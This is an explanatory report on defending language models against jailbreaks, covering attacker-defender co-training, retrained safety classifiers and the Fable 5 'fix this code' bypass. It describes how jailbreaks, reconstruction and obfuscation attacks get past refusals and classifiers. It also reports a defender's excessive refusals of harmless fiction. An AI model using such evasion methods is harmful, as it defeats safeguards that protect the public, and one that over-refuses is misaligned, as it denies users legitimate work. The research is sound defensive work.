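$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the winning reply, $y_l$ is the losing one, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. The loss falls as the winning reply becomes more likely relative to the losing one. The attacker's loss has the same form, with attacks in place of replies. Unlike GPO, which freezes one model while it trains the other, AdvGame updates both in every step.

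Paulus and colleagues trained two defenders this way. The table gives percentages. WildJailbreak contains disguised requests, both harmful and harmless, and DAN is a collection of role-play jailbreaks from the web. PAIR is an attack in which a model rewrites its prompt after each refusal.

| | Qwen2.5 7B, before | After | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench jailbreaks | 31.6 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 7.4 |
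| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 6.4 |
| Attack success, DAN | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 42.0 |
| Attack success, PAIR | 45.0 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 9.1 |
| Attack success, GCG suffixes | 61.6 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 24.4 |
| Disguised harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 69.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.8 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 41.0 |

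The Qwen defender became much safer and lost little of its usefulness. The Llama defender kept its general abilities but stopped answering three in ten of the harmless requests that only looked suspicious, and the old role-play jailbreaks still worked on it 42% of the time. GCG still worked on about a quarter of requests against both models. The attacker was trained to write readable text, so neither defender was trained on strings of odd characters like those GCG produces. Paulus's team suggest catching those with a filter that flags improbable text.

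It isn't clear how much the new reward rule contributed. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame that, like Self-RedTeam, uses numerical scores instead of paired comparisons. On Qwen, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 22.3% of the time against that version and 41.1% against Self-RedTeam. But the two differ both in the reward rule and in whether the attacker and defender share weights, so either difference could explain the gap.

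### GRPO and the attacker's head start

MAGIC, CHASE and AdvGRPO, all from 2026, use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each sample against others written for the same prompt. The model writes a group of $G$ samples, a judge gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each sample gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

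Training makes samples with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one attack in a group of four succeeds and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the successful attack has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the expected reward, whereas the older PPO algorithm usually needs a separate model to estimate it.

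A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all its samples for that prompt get the same reward. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) faced this problem when training its defender, Llama 3.1 8B, which refused nearly all samples for plain harmful requests and complied in nearly all samples for the attacker's rewrites. GRPO still raised the defender's refusal rate on the rewrites from 0% to 48%. To make refusal more reliable, the team sampled many more replies, picked the best refusals and fine-tuned the model on those together with ordinary helpful answers.

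Starting to train the attacker is also difficult, because safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) first trained its attacker on examples of 20 known rewriting strategies, with reasoning written by another model. Markasserithodi's team gave their attacker no examples of jailbreaks, so it had to discover what worked. Paulus's team used a Llama model with its refusals removed.

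Removing the attacker's refusals may not be enough, however. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, which trains the attacker alone before co-training begins. After that first stage, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen attacker succeeded on 72.5% of test requests against GPT-4.1 with a single prompt. A Llama model of similar size with its refusals removed, but no training in attack, succeeded on 14.1%. When co-training began without the first stage, the defender dominated, because refusing weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Skipping that stage also raised the average success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the finished defender from 21.8% to 32.1%. That difference is suggestive at best, because each version was run only three times and the results varied widely.

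The systems also differ in their rewards and schedules.

| System | What earns the attacker a reward | Order of training | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | An unsafe reply, and variety | Attacker and defender in turns | A fine-tuned model before RLHF |
| Self-RedTeam | The defender's loss, a faithful rewrite and the right format | One model learns both roles at once | Qwen2.5 3B, 7B and 14B; Llama 3.1 8B |
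| AdvGame | A faithful rewrite that gets the wrong kind of reply | Both models in every step | Qwen2.5 7B; Llama 3.1 8B |
| MAGIC | The defender's loss, and the right format | In turns | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B; Llama 3.1 8B |
| CHASE | A specific, convincing answer that serves the original request | A full attacker run, then a full defender run, for up to three rounds | Llama 3.1 8B |
| AdvGRPO | A harmful reply, and a well-made prompt | Switching every 10 steps | Qwen2.5 7B |

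CHASE multiplies the attacker's score for getting past the refusal by its score for keeping the original intent. An attack that scores 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second receives 0.09, whereas an average would give it 0.5. This stops the attacker from earning a high reward by turning a harmful request into a harmless one.

Four of the teams tested a Qwen2.5 7B defender on WildJailbreak, and three of them also ran PAIR. The table lists the percentages each team measured before and after training.

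| System | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, PAIR | Disguised harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4 → 48.9 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 99.2 → 97.9 |
| AdvGame | 69.6 → 8.5 | 45.0 → 7.2 | 100.0 → 94.4 |
| MAGIC | 70.1 → 19.8 | 44.4 → 25.3 | 99.2 → 96.8 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 85.9 → 31.7 | not given | 99.2 → 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 85.9 → 21.2 | not given | 99.2 → 88.8 |

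AdvGame has the lowest attack success rates, and AdvGRPO's larger attacker produced a safer defender that also refused more. But the teams used different judges, so their attack success rates for the same original model before this training range from 69.6% to 86.4% on the same benchmark. Small differences between systems are therefore weak evidence that one is safer than another.

The same problem affects one of AdvGRPO's claimed advantages. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defenders answer 93.6% or 95.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, compared with 81.2% for AdvGame's defender. They took AdvGame's figure from Paulus's paper, where the untrained Qwen model scored 82.4%. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' own tests, the untrained model scored 95.6%. AdvGame's training therefore lowered the score by about one point, and AdvGRPO's lowered it by between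 zero and two.

### Does the attacker have to keep learning?

Three of the teams also trained a defender against attacks that didn't improve. Paulus's team rewarded one attacker only for producing correctly formatted rewrites. WildJailbreak attacks then succeeded against the Qwen defender 16.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% when the attacker kept learning. Two less conspicuous design choices had larger effects. Replacing the judge's comparisons with separate scores for each reply raised the rate to 30.8%. AdvGame generates its training text with a running average of recent versions of each model, and using only the latest version raised the rate to 49.5%.

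In MAGIC, training the attacker alongside the defender made the defender more useful but not safer. A defender trained against a frozen attacker was slightly safer on WildJailbreak, where 12.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 19.8% for the full system. But it answered only 81.2% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 94.5% for the full system, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate was about ten points lower. For Self-RedTeam, again on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, 50.5% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after co-training. Both training runs also included ordinary helpful answers.

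A moving attacker does seem to help, then, but a better training signal can matter more, as SecOPD's results on prompt injection also suggested.

### Broad protection from narrow attacks

CHASE offers the clearest evidence that training against a learned attacker also protects a model from unfamiliar attacks. After one round of training, Markasserithodi and colleagues attacked the defender with five methods absent from its training: PAIR, a tree search called TAP, a genetic algorithm called AutoDAN, persuasion techniques, and translation into languages such as Zulu. They scored each reply from 0 (a refusal) to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing harmful answers. The mean score fell 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272.

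They then repeated the procedure with attacks collected from PAIR in place of the learned ones. That defender resisted PAIR very well, with reductions of 87% and 72% on the two sets of requests. It did much worse against most of the other methods, and its mean score fell by only 28.6%. Since only the attacks changed, this is good evidence that training on the learned attacks gave the defender more general resistance.

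It is weaker evidence for co-training, because in the first round the attacker trained only against the original model, and the defender then trained on a fixed collection of the attacker's successful attacks. Two more rounds, in which each model trained against an updated opponent, brought the mean reduction to 76.0%.

Bullwinkel's team found that their attackers settled on a few ways to frame a request as training went on. GRPO does little to prevent this. A framing that works scores above the group average and becomes more common, and once every attack in the group uses it successfully, the advantages are zero and nothing pushes the attacker to try another. The team tried two published methods for keeping word choice varied. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other kept the wording varied while the attacker's main strategy stayed the same. The team suspects that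 this narrowing explains why DAN jailbreaks still worked on their defenders about a quarter of the time.

These findings are compatible because training against a narrow attacker can still give broad protection if other attacks rely on the same idea. CHASE's attacker settled largely on fiction and role play, which are also common in other jailbreaks. Its defender improved most against AutoDAN, TAP and persuasion, and less against PAIR, which adapts to each refusal. Translated requests had drawn almost nothing harmful from the original model, but they became slightly more successful against the defender, as their score rose from 0.040 to 0.115.

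The defender's mistakes also suggest that it learned to recognise a framing. It refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it answered only 44.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest. It answered 96% of XSTest's questions about the privacy of public figures but only 8% of its harmless questions about games and fiction. Its score on MT-Bench fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of ten. Markasserithodi's team present the refusals of fiction as a reasonable trade-off for closing off a popular kind of jailbreak, though they would be a serious drawback for someone writing a crime novel. The team took these measurements after the first round, so the side effects of the later improvements are unknown.

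Co-training doesn't always narrow the range of attacks, either. Liu's team sorted attacks into 35 tactics. An attacker facing a fixed defender used one tactic 86.3% of the time, while no tactic exceeded 30% in Self-RedTeam, apparently because the attacker had to keep adapting as the defender changed. Self-RedTeam doesn't use GRPO, which might explain the contrast with AdvGRPO, though the two systems differ in many other ways.

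Members of MAGIC's team later found that its attacker had collapsed as training continued. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that its average success rate against four models it hadn't trained against fell from 43.9% after 150 training steps to 14.3% after 300. A model with no attack training averaged 33.5%. The researchers also warn that a defender can forget how to resist old attacks once the attacker stops using them.

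DACE tries to prevent both failures. It sorts attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, and gives the attacker a bonus for filling neglected cells:

$$R_{\mathrm{div}}(x) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{H(\mathcal{A} \cup \{x\}) - H(\mathcal{A})}{\max_b \big[H(\mathcal{A} \cup \{x_b\}) - H(\mathcal{A})\big]}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the archive of successful attacks so far, and $H$ is its entropy, which is highest when the attacks are spread evenly over the cells. The denominator is the largest increase in entropy that one new attack could produce, so an attack in the emptiest cell gets a bonus of 1 however large the archive grows. To prevent forgetting, the defender also keeps training on archived attacks, mainly those that have often succeeded recently and those whose success rate is still uncertain.

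After 300 steps, DACE's attacker succeeded 67.7% of the time on the same four models. The defender also improved. On Qwen2.5 7B, PAIR succeeded 17.8% of the time against DACE's defender and 25.3% against MAGIC's. Variety may not fully explain these gains. Late in training, DACE's attacks reached 88% of the cells and MAGIC's reached 46%, but their entropies were almost the same, at 3.46 and 3.38. These are equivalent to an even spread over about 32 and 29 cells. DACE's attacker had tried many more strategies but rarely used most of them.

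### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Several of these papers prove that the ideal result of the game is safe. That result is an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Liu's team assume that a refusal always scores zero. If the replies to some prompt had a negative average score, the attacker would gain by sending it and the defender would then gain by refusing, so the two would not be at equilibrium. Wen and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the defender gives the best possible reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. Under that definition, no reply the defender might give has a negative score. In both proofs, "safe" means safe according to the judge that supplies the scores.

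Under the stricter definition, the attacker has no effect on the ideal defender, since the best reply to a prompt doesn't depend on who sends it or how often. Paulus's team make the same observation about AdvGame. This assumes a defender that can choose its reply to each prompt separately. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning to refuse one request changes its replies to others. It also sees only a tiny fraction of possible prompts before training stops. AdvGame's training stopped after 1,000 steps or 48 hours, whichever came first. In a run that short, the attacker matters because it chooses which prompts the defender trains on.

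Zheng's team did prove something about the route to equilibrium. They measured the distance from it by

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi, \rho) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \rho) - \min_{\rho'} J(\pi, \rho')$$

where $J$ is the game's score, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker to lower. The gap is zero at equilibrium, and they showed that it shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. Halving that bound takes four times as many rounds. The proof also assumes that each side finds its exact best strategy in every round, and it applies to the average of all the strategies used along the way. The trained system returns the models from the last round.

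The second term of the gap describes how the finished defender performs against the strongest possible attacker. Estimating it requires freezing the defender and building the best attack possible, as Nasr's team did for twelve published defences. The attacker trained alongside the defender is a poor substitute for such an attack. MAGIC's final attacker succeeded against MAGIC's defender 3.8% of the time, while the automated attack AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 54.7% of the time. The two tests used different requests, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

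Two rival teams tested Self-RedTeam and found a smaller proportional benefit than its developers did. In the developers' tests on Qwen2.5 7B, co-training cut the success rate of PAIR attacks by 39%, from 30.5% to 18.5%. Wen's team measured a cut of 28%, from 44.4% to 31.9%, and Paulus's team a cut of 17%, from 45.0% to 37.2%. Some of this variation may come from different judges and settings. PAIR adapts to a model's refusals, but it is a general method that wasn't designed to beat Self-RedTeam, so these tests are less demanding than those Nasr's team ran. The figures given here for AdvGame, MAGIC, CHASE and AdvGRPO come from their own developers.

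Defenders trained this way remain vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation. Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC's Qwen2.5 7B defender with X-Teaming, an attack that plans a series of messages leading up to a harmful request and tries ten plans for each request. The attack succeeded on 94.9% of requests against the original model and 85.4% against the defender. Yu and colleagues later ran the same attack on DACE's defender, which they had trained only on single-prompt attacks, and it succeeded on 79.1%.

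## Safety classifiers retrained after release

Co-training ends before release, but attackers keep finding new jailbreaks afterwards. A developer who learns of one can retrain the main model to resist it, or leave the main model unchanged and retrain the safety classifier that screens its inputs or outputs.

### Why change the classifier

A safety classifier is usually much smaller than the model it protects, so retraining it takes less time and computing power. It only judges whether text is harmful, so the developer mainly has to check that it still blocks the right text. Retraining the main model can have side effects, as CHASE's training did on ordinary conversation, and the developer needs a full set of tests to find them.

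Retraining the main model may also not work well. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that when they fine-tuned a model to resist attacks that had succeeded, the improvement didn't reliably carry over between settings, such as from text to code. This was one reason their team at Anthropic turned to classifiers.

A classifier also gives the developer a simple control. It assigns each text $x$ a score $s(x)$, and the system blocks the text if the score is above a threshold $t$. Two rates describe the result:

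$$\mathrm{TPR}(t) = \Pr[s(x) > t \mid x \text{ harmful}], \qquad \mathrm{FPR}(t) = \Pr[s(x) > t \mid x \text{ harmless}]$$

Evaluations of a safety classifier measure the share of harmful texts it catches and its false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold for flagging a text raises both. A fair comparison of two classifiers therefore measures the share each catches at the same false-positive rate.

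### Learning from one example of each attack

In 2024, attackers were publicly breaking even strong new defences, including Circuit Breakers, within hours of release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore ran the first systematic test of how well a developer could recover after seeing just a few successful attacks. They assumed that the developer could recognise harmful replies, but only after sending them.

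The team used six kinds of jailbreak, including enciphered requests, conversations that escalate gradually, and very long prompts filled with examples of a model complying. They also prepared an unseen variant of each, such as a different cipher for the enciphered requests.

For each kind of jailbreak, a language model read one successful example, summarised its strategy and made 1,000 attempts to write similar attacks for other harmful requests. The team then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter classifier from Meta that screens inputs, on these attacks and on harmless queries. They set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

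Across three protected models, including GPT-4o, the average attack success rate fell by 99.6% on the kinds of attack the classifier had trained on and by 93.6% on the unseen variants. A simpler method, in which a model wrote text-matching rules to filter out the attacks, also worked well on the original attacks, but its effectiveness dropped much more on the variants than the classifier's did.

The generated attacks accounted for much of the improvement. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on repeated copies of the one observed example, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average. When they used the full set of generated attacks, the success rate was about 1.3%. The quality of the generating model mattered less. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest cut the success rate by about 40%, and the improvement wasn't steady.

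The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless queries. Peng's team thought this was partly because the harmless queries in training and testing came from the same public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The test was also static, since the team had fixed the unseen variants in advance, and they warned that attackers who knew the method might exploit it.

Rapid response also depends on the developer finding the first example of an attack in time. If a single harmful reply can cause great damage, a patch may come too late. Peng's team expected the approach to work better where misuse requires many exchanges with the model, because the developer then has a chance to step in.

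Later systems automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that detects prompts unlike its training data and learns from them. In tests with successive waves of new jailbreaks, it reached its best performance after a median of two updates, though some waves took as many as 38. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes six rounds of retraining a 1.7-billion-parameter classifier in production. These rounds addressed threats including three new jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harm that the classifier hadn't covered.

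### Written rules and synthetic attacks

Rapid response starts from an attack that somebody has already used, whereas Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a constitution, a written list of what the system should allow and block. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but those for mustard gas are not.

A model without refusal training writes requests and replies for every harmful and harmless category on the list. The developer then translates, rephrases and rewrites these in the style of known jailbreaks, and also uses a model to generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The developer trains the classifiers on the results and a large pool of ordinary harmless text. To cover a new threat, the developer edits the rules and generates new data.

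The 2025 system had two classifiers. The input classifier read the prompt. The output classifier had a harder job, because users see a reply while the model is still writing it. After each token it estimated the probability $p_\tau$ that the complete reply would be harmful, and the system stopped the reply as soon as

$$\max_{\tau \le t}\, p_\tau > c$$

where $t$ is the current token and $c$ is the threshold. A single false spike can therefore cut off a harmless answer. Sharma and colleagues first trained the classifier on its score at each token, which made learning stable, and gradually switched to the highest score so far, which is closer to how the system uses it. They also trained the input classifier to block prompts that tried to set up a private code, since the output classifier might not understand the coded reply.

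### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack prototype safety classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. They were given ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single technique that got detailed answers to all ten. An answer counted as detailed if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave.

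Sharma's team estimated that the participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. Many of the best reports exploited the grading, by turning a question into a more innocent one or by producing very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected details.

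One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the team traced it to an error in the software around the output classifier. The system had been sending up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply.

The team also replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system. Without any safeguards, the model gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and safety training alone reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because participants had often changed the meaning of the questions.

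The prototype wasn't usable, however, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers, more categories of harmless content and recalibrated thresholds. Its classifiers reduced the success rate of a large set of computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

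In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Much of the improvement over the prototype came from better methods, but some came from covering fewer topics. When Sharma's team applied the same methods to the prototype's wider set of topics, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

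In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did after that. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

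The challenge was easier than a real attack in one respect, because participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and retrained them once it found a weakness. The challenge therefore measured how long a fixed classifier lasts against people who adapt to it.

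### A million harmless requests

Even a very low false-positive rate affects many people when a service is large. Suppose that a million harmless requests arrive each day and the classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It then blocks

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000$$

harmless requests a day. Suppose that 100 harmful requests arrive on the same day, and that the classifier catches 95 of them. The share of blocked requests that are actually harmful is

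$$\frac{95}{95 + 1{,}000} \approx 8.7\%$$

More than 90% of the blocked requests are harmless, even though the classifier allows 99.9% of harmless requests. A single block is therefore weak evidence against a user, though repeated blocks are stronger.

Classifiers also block harmless requests more often in some subjects than in others. Sharma's team found that their improved classifiers raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions, so an average over all traffic understates how much they inconvenience chemists. Anthropic lets some users work without these classifiers after manually checking their organisation's legitimacy and information security.

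### Reading the prompt and the reply together

Anthropic put Constitutional Classifiers into production with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the original design, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) addresses. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless-looking material and has the model reassemble them, so the request reaches the input classifier only in fragments. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by replacing dangerous words with innocent ones. An output classifier without access to the prompt may be unable to detect what the substitutes mean.

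Both attacks exploited the separation between the two classifiers. Cunningham's team replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the reply together with the prompt. The new classifier was harder to evade but took 50% more compute to run.

They reduced the cost by screening in two stages. If a cheap first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange and passes a share $q$ of exchanges to a more accurate second stage costing $c_2$, the average cost is

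$$c_1 + q\,c_2$$

The first stage can produce many false positives without users noticing, because a flagged exchange just goes to the second stage. In the team's first version, $c_1$ was about a third of $c_2$ and $q$ was about 10%, so the average compute per exchange was about $0.43\,c_2$.

The final version replaced the first stage with a linear probe, a very simple detector that reads the main model's internal activity. It estimates the probability of harm at each token as

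$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of numbers the model has computed at that token, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The main model has to compute $\psi_t$ anyway, so $c_1$ is close to zero. About 5.5% of traffic went on to the second stage, which makes the average cost about $0.055\,c_2$, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure.

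Such a probe is hard to train because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin the same way, and ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for that shared beginning towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues gave each token a weight proportional to $e^{\bar z_t/\tau}$, where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, averaged over 16 tokens, and $\tau$ is a constant. Low-scoring tokens then have little effect on training, while high scores in a harmless exchange are penalized heavily. The averaging prevents a single odd word from triggering the probe.

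For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the probe's score with that of an external classifier. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they caught more attacks than either did alone, and more than a pair of external classifiers did.

The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

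| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming queries | Production traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

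The final design is clearly much cheaper. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it costs about 1% as much to run as Claude Opus 4. Its safety advantage is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. Testing found one in 198,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the first design's rate, and that difference could be luck. The three newer designs together had eight, compared with about 19 expected at that rate. This is better evidence of progress, although Anthropic changed some of the questions and the payments between rounds.

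The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% for the original system to 0.05% for the final one, but the 0.38% came from the small sample of conversations in 2025. In Cunningham's measurements on production traffic, the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the drop was only about a third. In the same measurements, the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

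Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final design and found no universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. Outside experts had found one for the preceding two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed that an automated attack can generate universal jailbreaks even against systems protected by such classifiers.

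### A second model to fool

One objection is that attackers can just target the classifier instead, since it is a neural network too. Attackers who adapted to the small detectors in Nasr's tests usually got past them. A classifier may also be less capable than the model it guards. AISI, like Wei's team before it, notes that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor can't interpret.

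The reply is that an attacker now has to fool both models with the same attack. The chance of success is

$$\Pr[\text{harmful answer}] \times \Pr[\text{classifier misses it} \mid \text{harmful answer}]$$

and the disguises that raise the second factor tend to make the answer worse. Cunningham's team tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a test of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Someone who needs correct instructions and can't check them would be poorly served by either. But the large difference between the two also suggests that attackers could find disguises that do less damage.

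Attacking the best-protected systems also takes more work than it used to. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort on the later one. Companies had added several kinds of protection in the meantime, so the increase isn't due to classifiers alone. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

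How much this extra effort protects anyone depends on what happens after an attack succeeds. Sharma's team gave the example of a dangerous project with many steps, where the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. With ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. That calculation assumes the steps are independent, but a universal jailbreak is dangerous because it works on nearly all of them. Once someone has found one, others can use it with almost no effort.

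The developer therefore has to find and patch such attacks before they spread, and classifiers make this easier than safety training alone does. Failed attempts trigger the classifiers, so the developer can spot an attacker before an attack works. The developer can also retrain the classifiers without changing the main model, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks that get past the classifiers, and it hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for such jailbreaks.

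Attackers will probably keep finding ways around any classifier, but the evidence supports retraining classifiers on hosted services to block a narrow subject such as biological weapons. Few people have a legitimate need for that information, so a strict threshold inconveniences few legitimate users. The case is weaker for harmful requests that closely resemble everyday ones, and it fails for open-weight models because anyone running one can switch the classifier off. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems are still worthwhile because delaying misuse gives governments and others time to prepare before cheaper models without safeguards catch up.

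## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because researchers had found a way round its safeguards. Nobody could use the model for nearly three weeks. Anthropic brought it back with a retrained safety classifier, which stopped the reported technique but also blocked ordinary programming work more often.

### From release to shutdown

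Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, with classifiers meant to block dangerous cyber work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on such safeguards in the month before launch. It gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

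Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that testers inside and outside the company had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. They did find more limited jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

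Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found another bypass. Amazon called administration officials about it on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the matter with the White House and that President Trump agreed to act.

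Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m.

The directive used export controls, under which giving a foreign national access to a technology counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. It therefore covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. CNAS describes the directive as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

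### A request to fix code

The most detailed outside account of the bypass comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Anthropic showed her Amazon's paper, and she believed no other outside expert had read it. She told The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that Anthropic wasn't paying her.

According to Moussouris, in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the patches, using several manual steps.

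The model has to find a flaw before it can patch it. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) pointed out that an attacker could therefore look for weaknesses in someone else's software by asking the model to fix it. Most jailbreaks disguise a harmful request, but this one didn't need to, because programmers ask for the same thing every day and the wording doesn't distinguish them from an attacker.

On 12 June, Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It later added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This is more serious because Anthropic intends Fable's classifiers to block exploit writing. Moussouris mentioned only scripts for testing patches. Such a script may have to trigger the flaw to check the repair, so the two accounts may describe the same code.

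Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Eight models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. An attacker would therefore have gained little from these particular outputs.

The comparison is weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. If asking for a fix got past the classifiers on easy flaws, it might also have worked on a subtle flaw that only Fable could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but tests on flaws that weaker models can find don't rule out that it could.

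### The dispute over perfect robustness

The government's letter to Anthropic gave no specific reasons, though officials gave some elsewhere. The administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. An official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic should have fixed the bypass or paused access, but had dismissed it as isolated.

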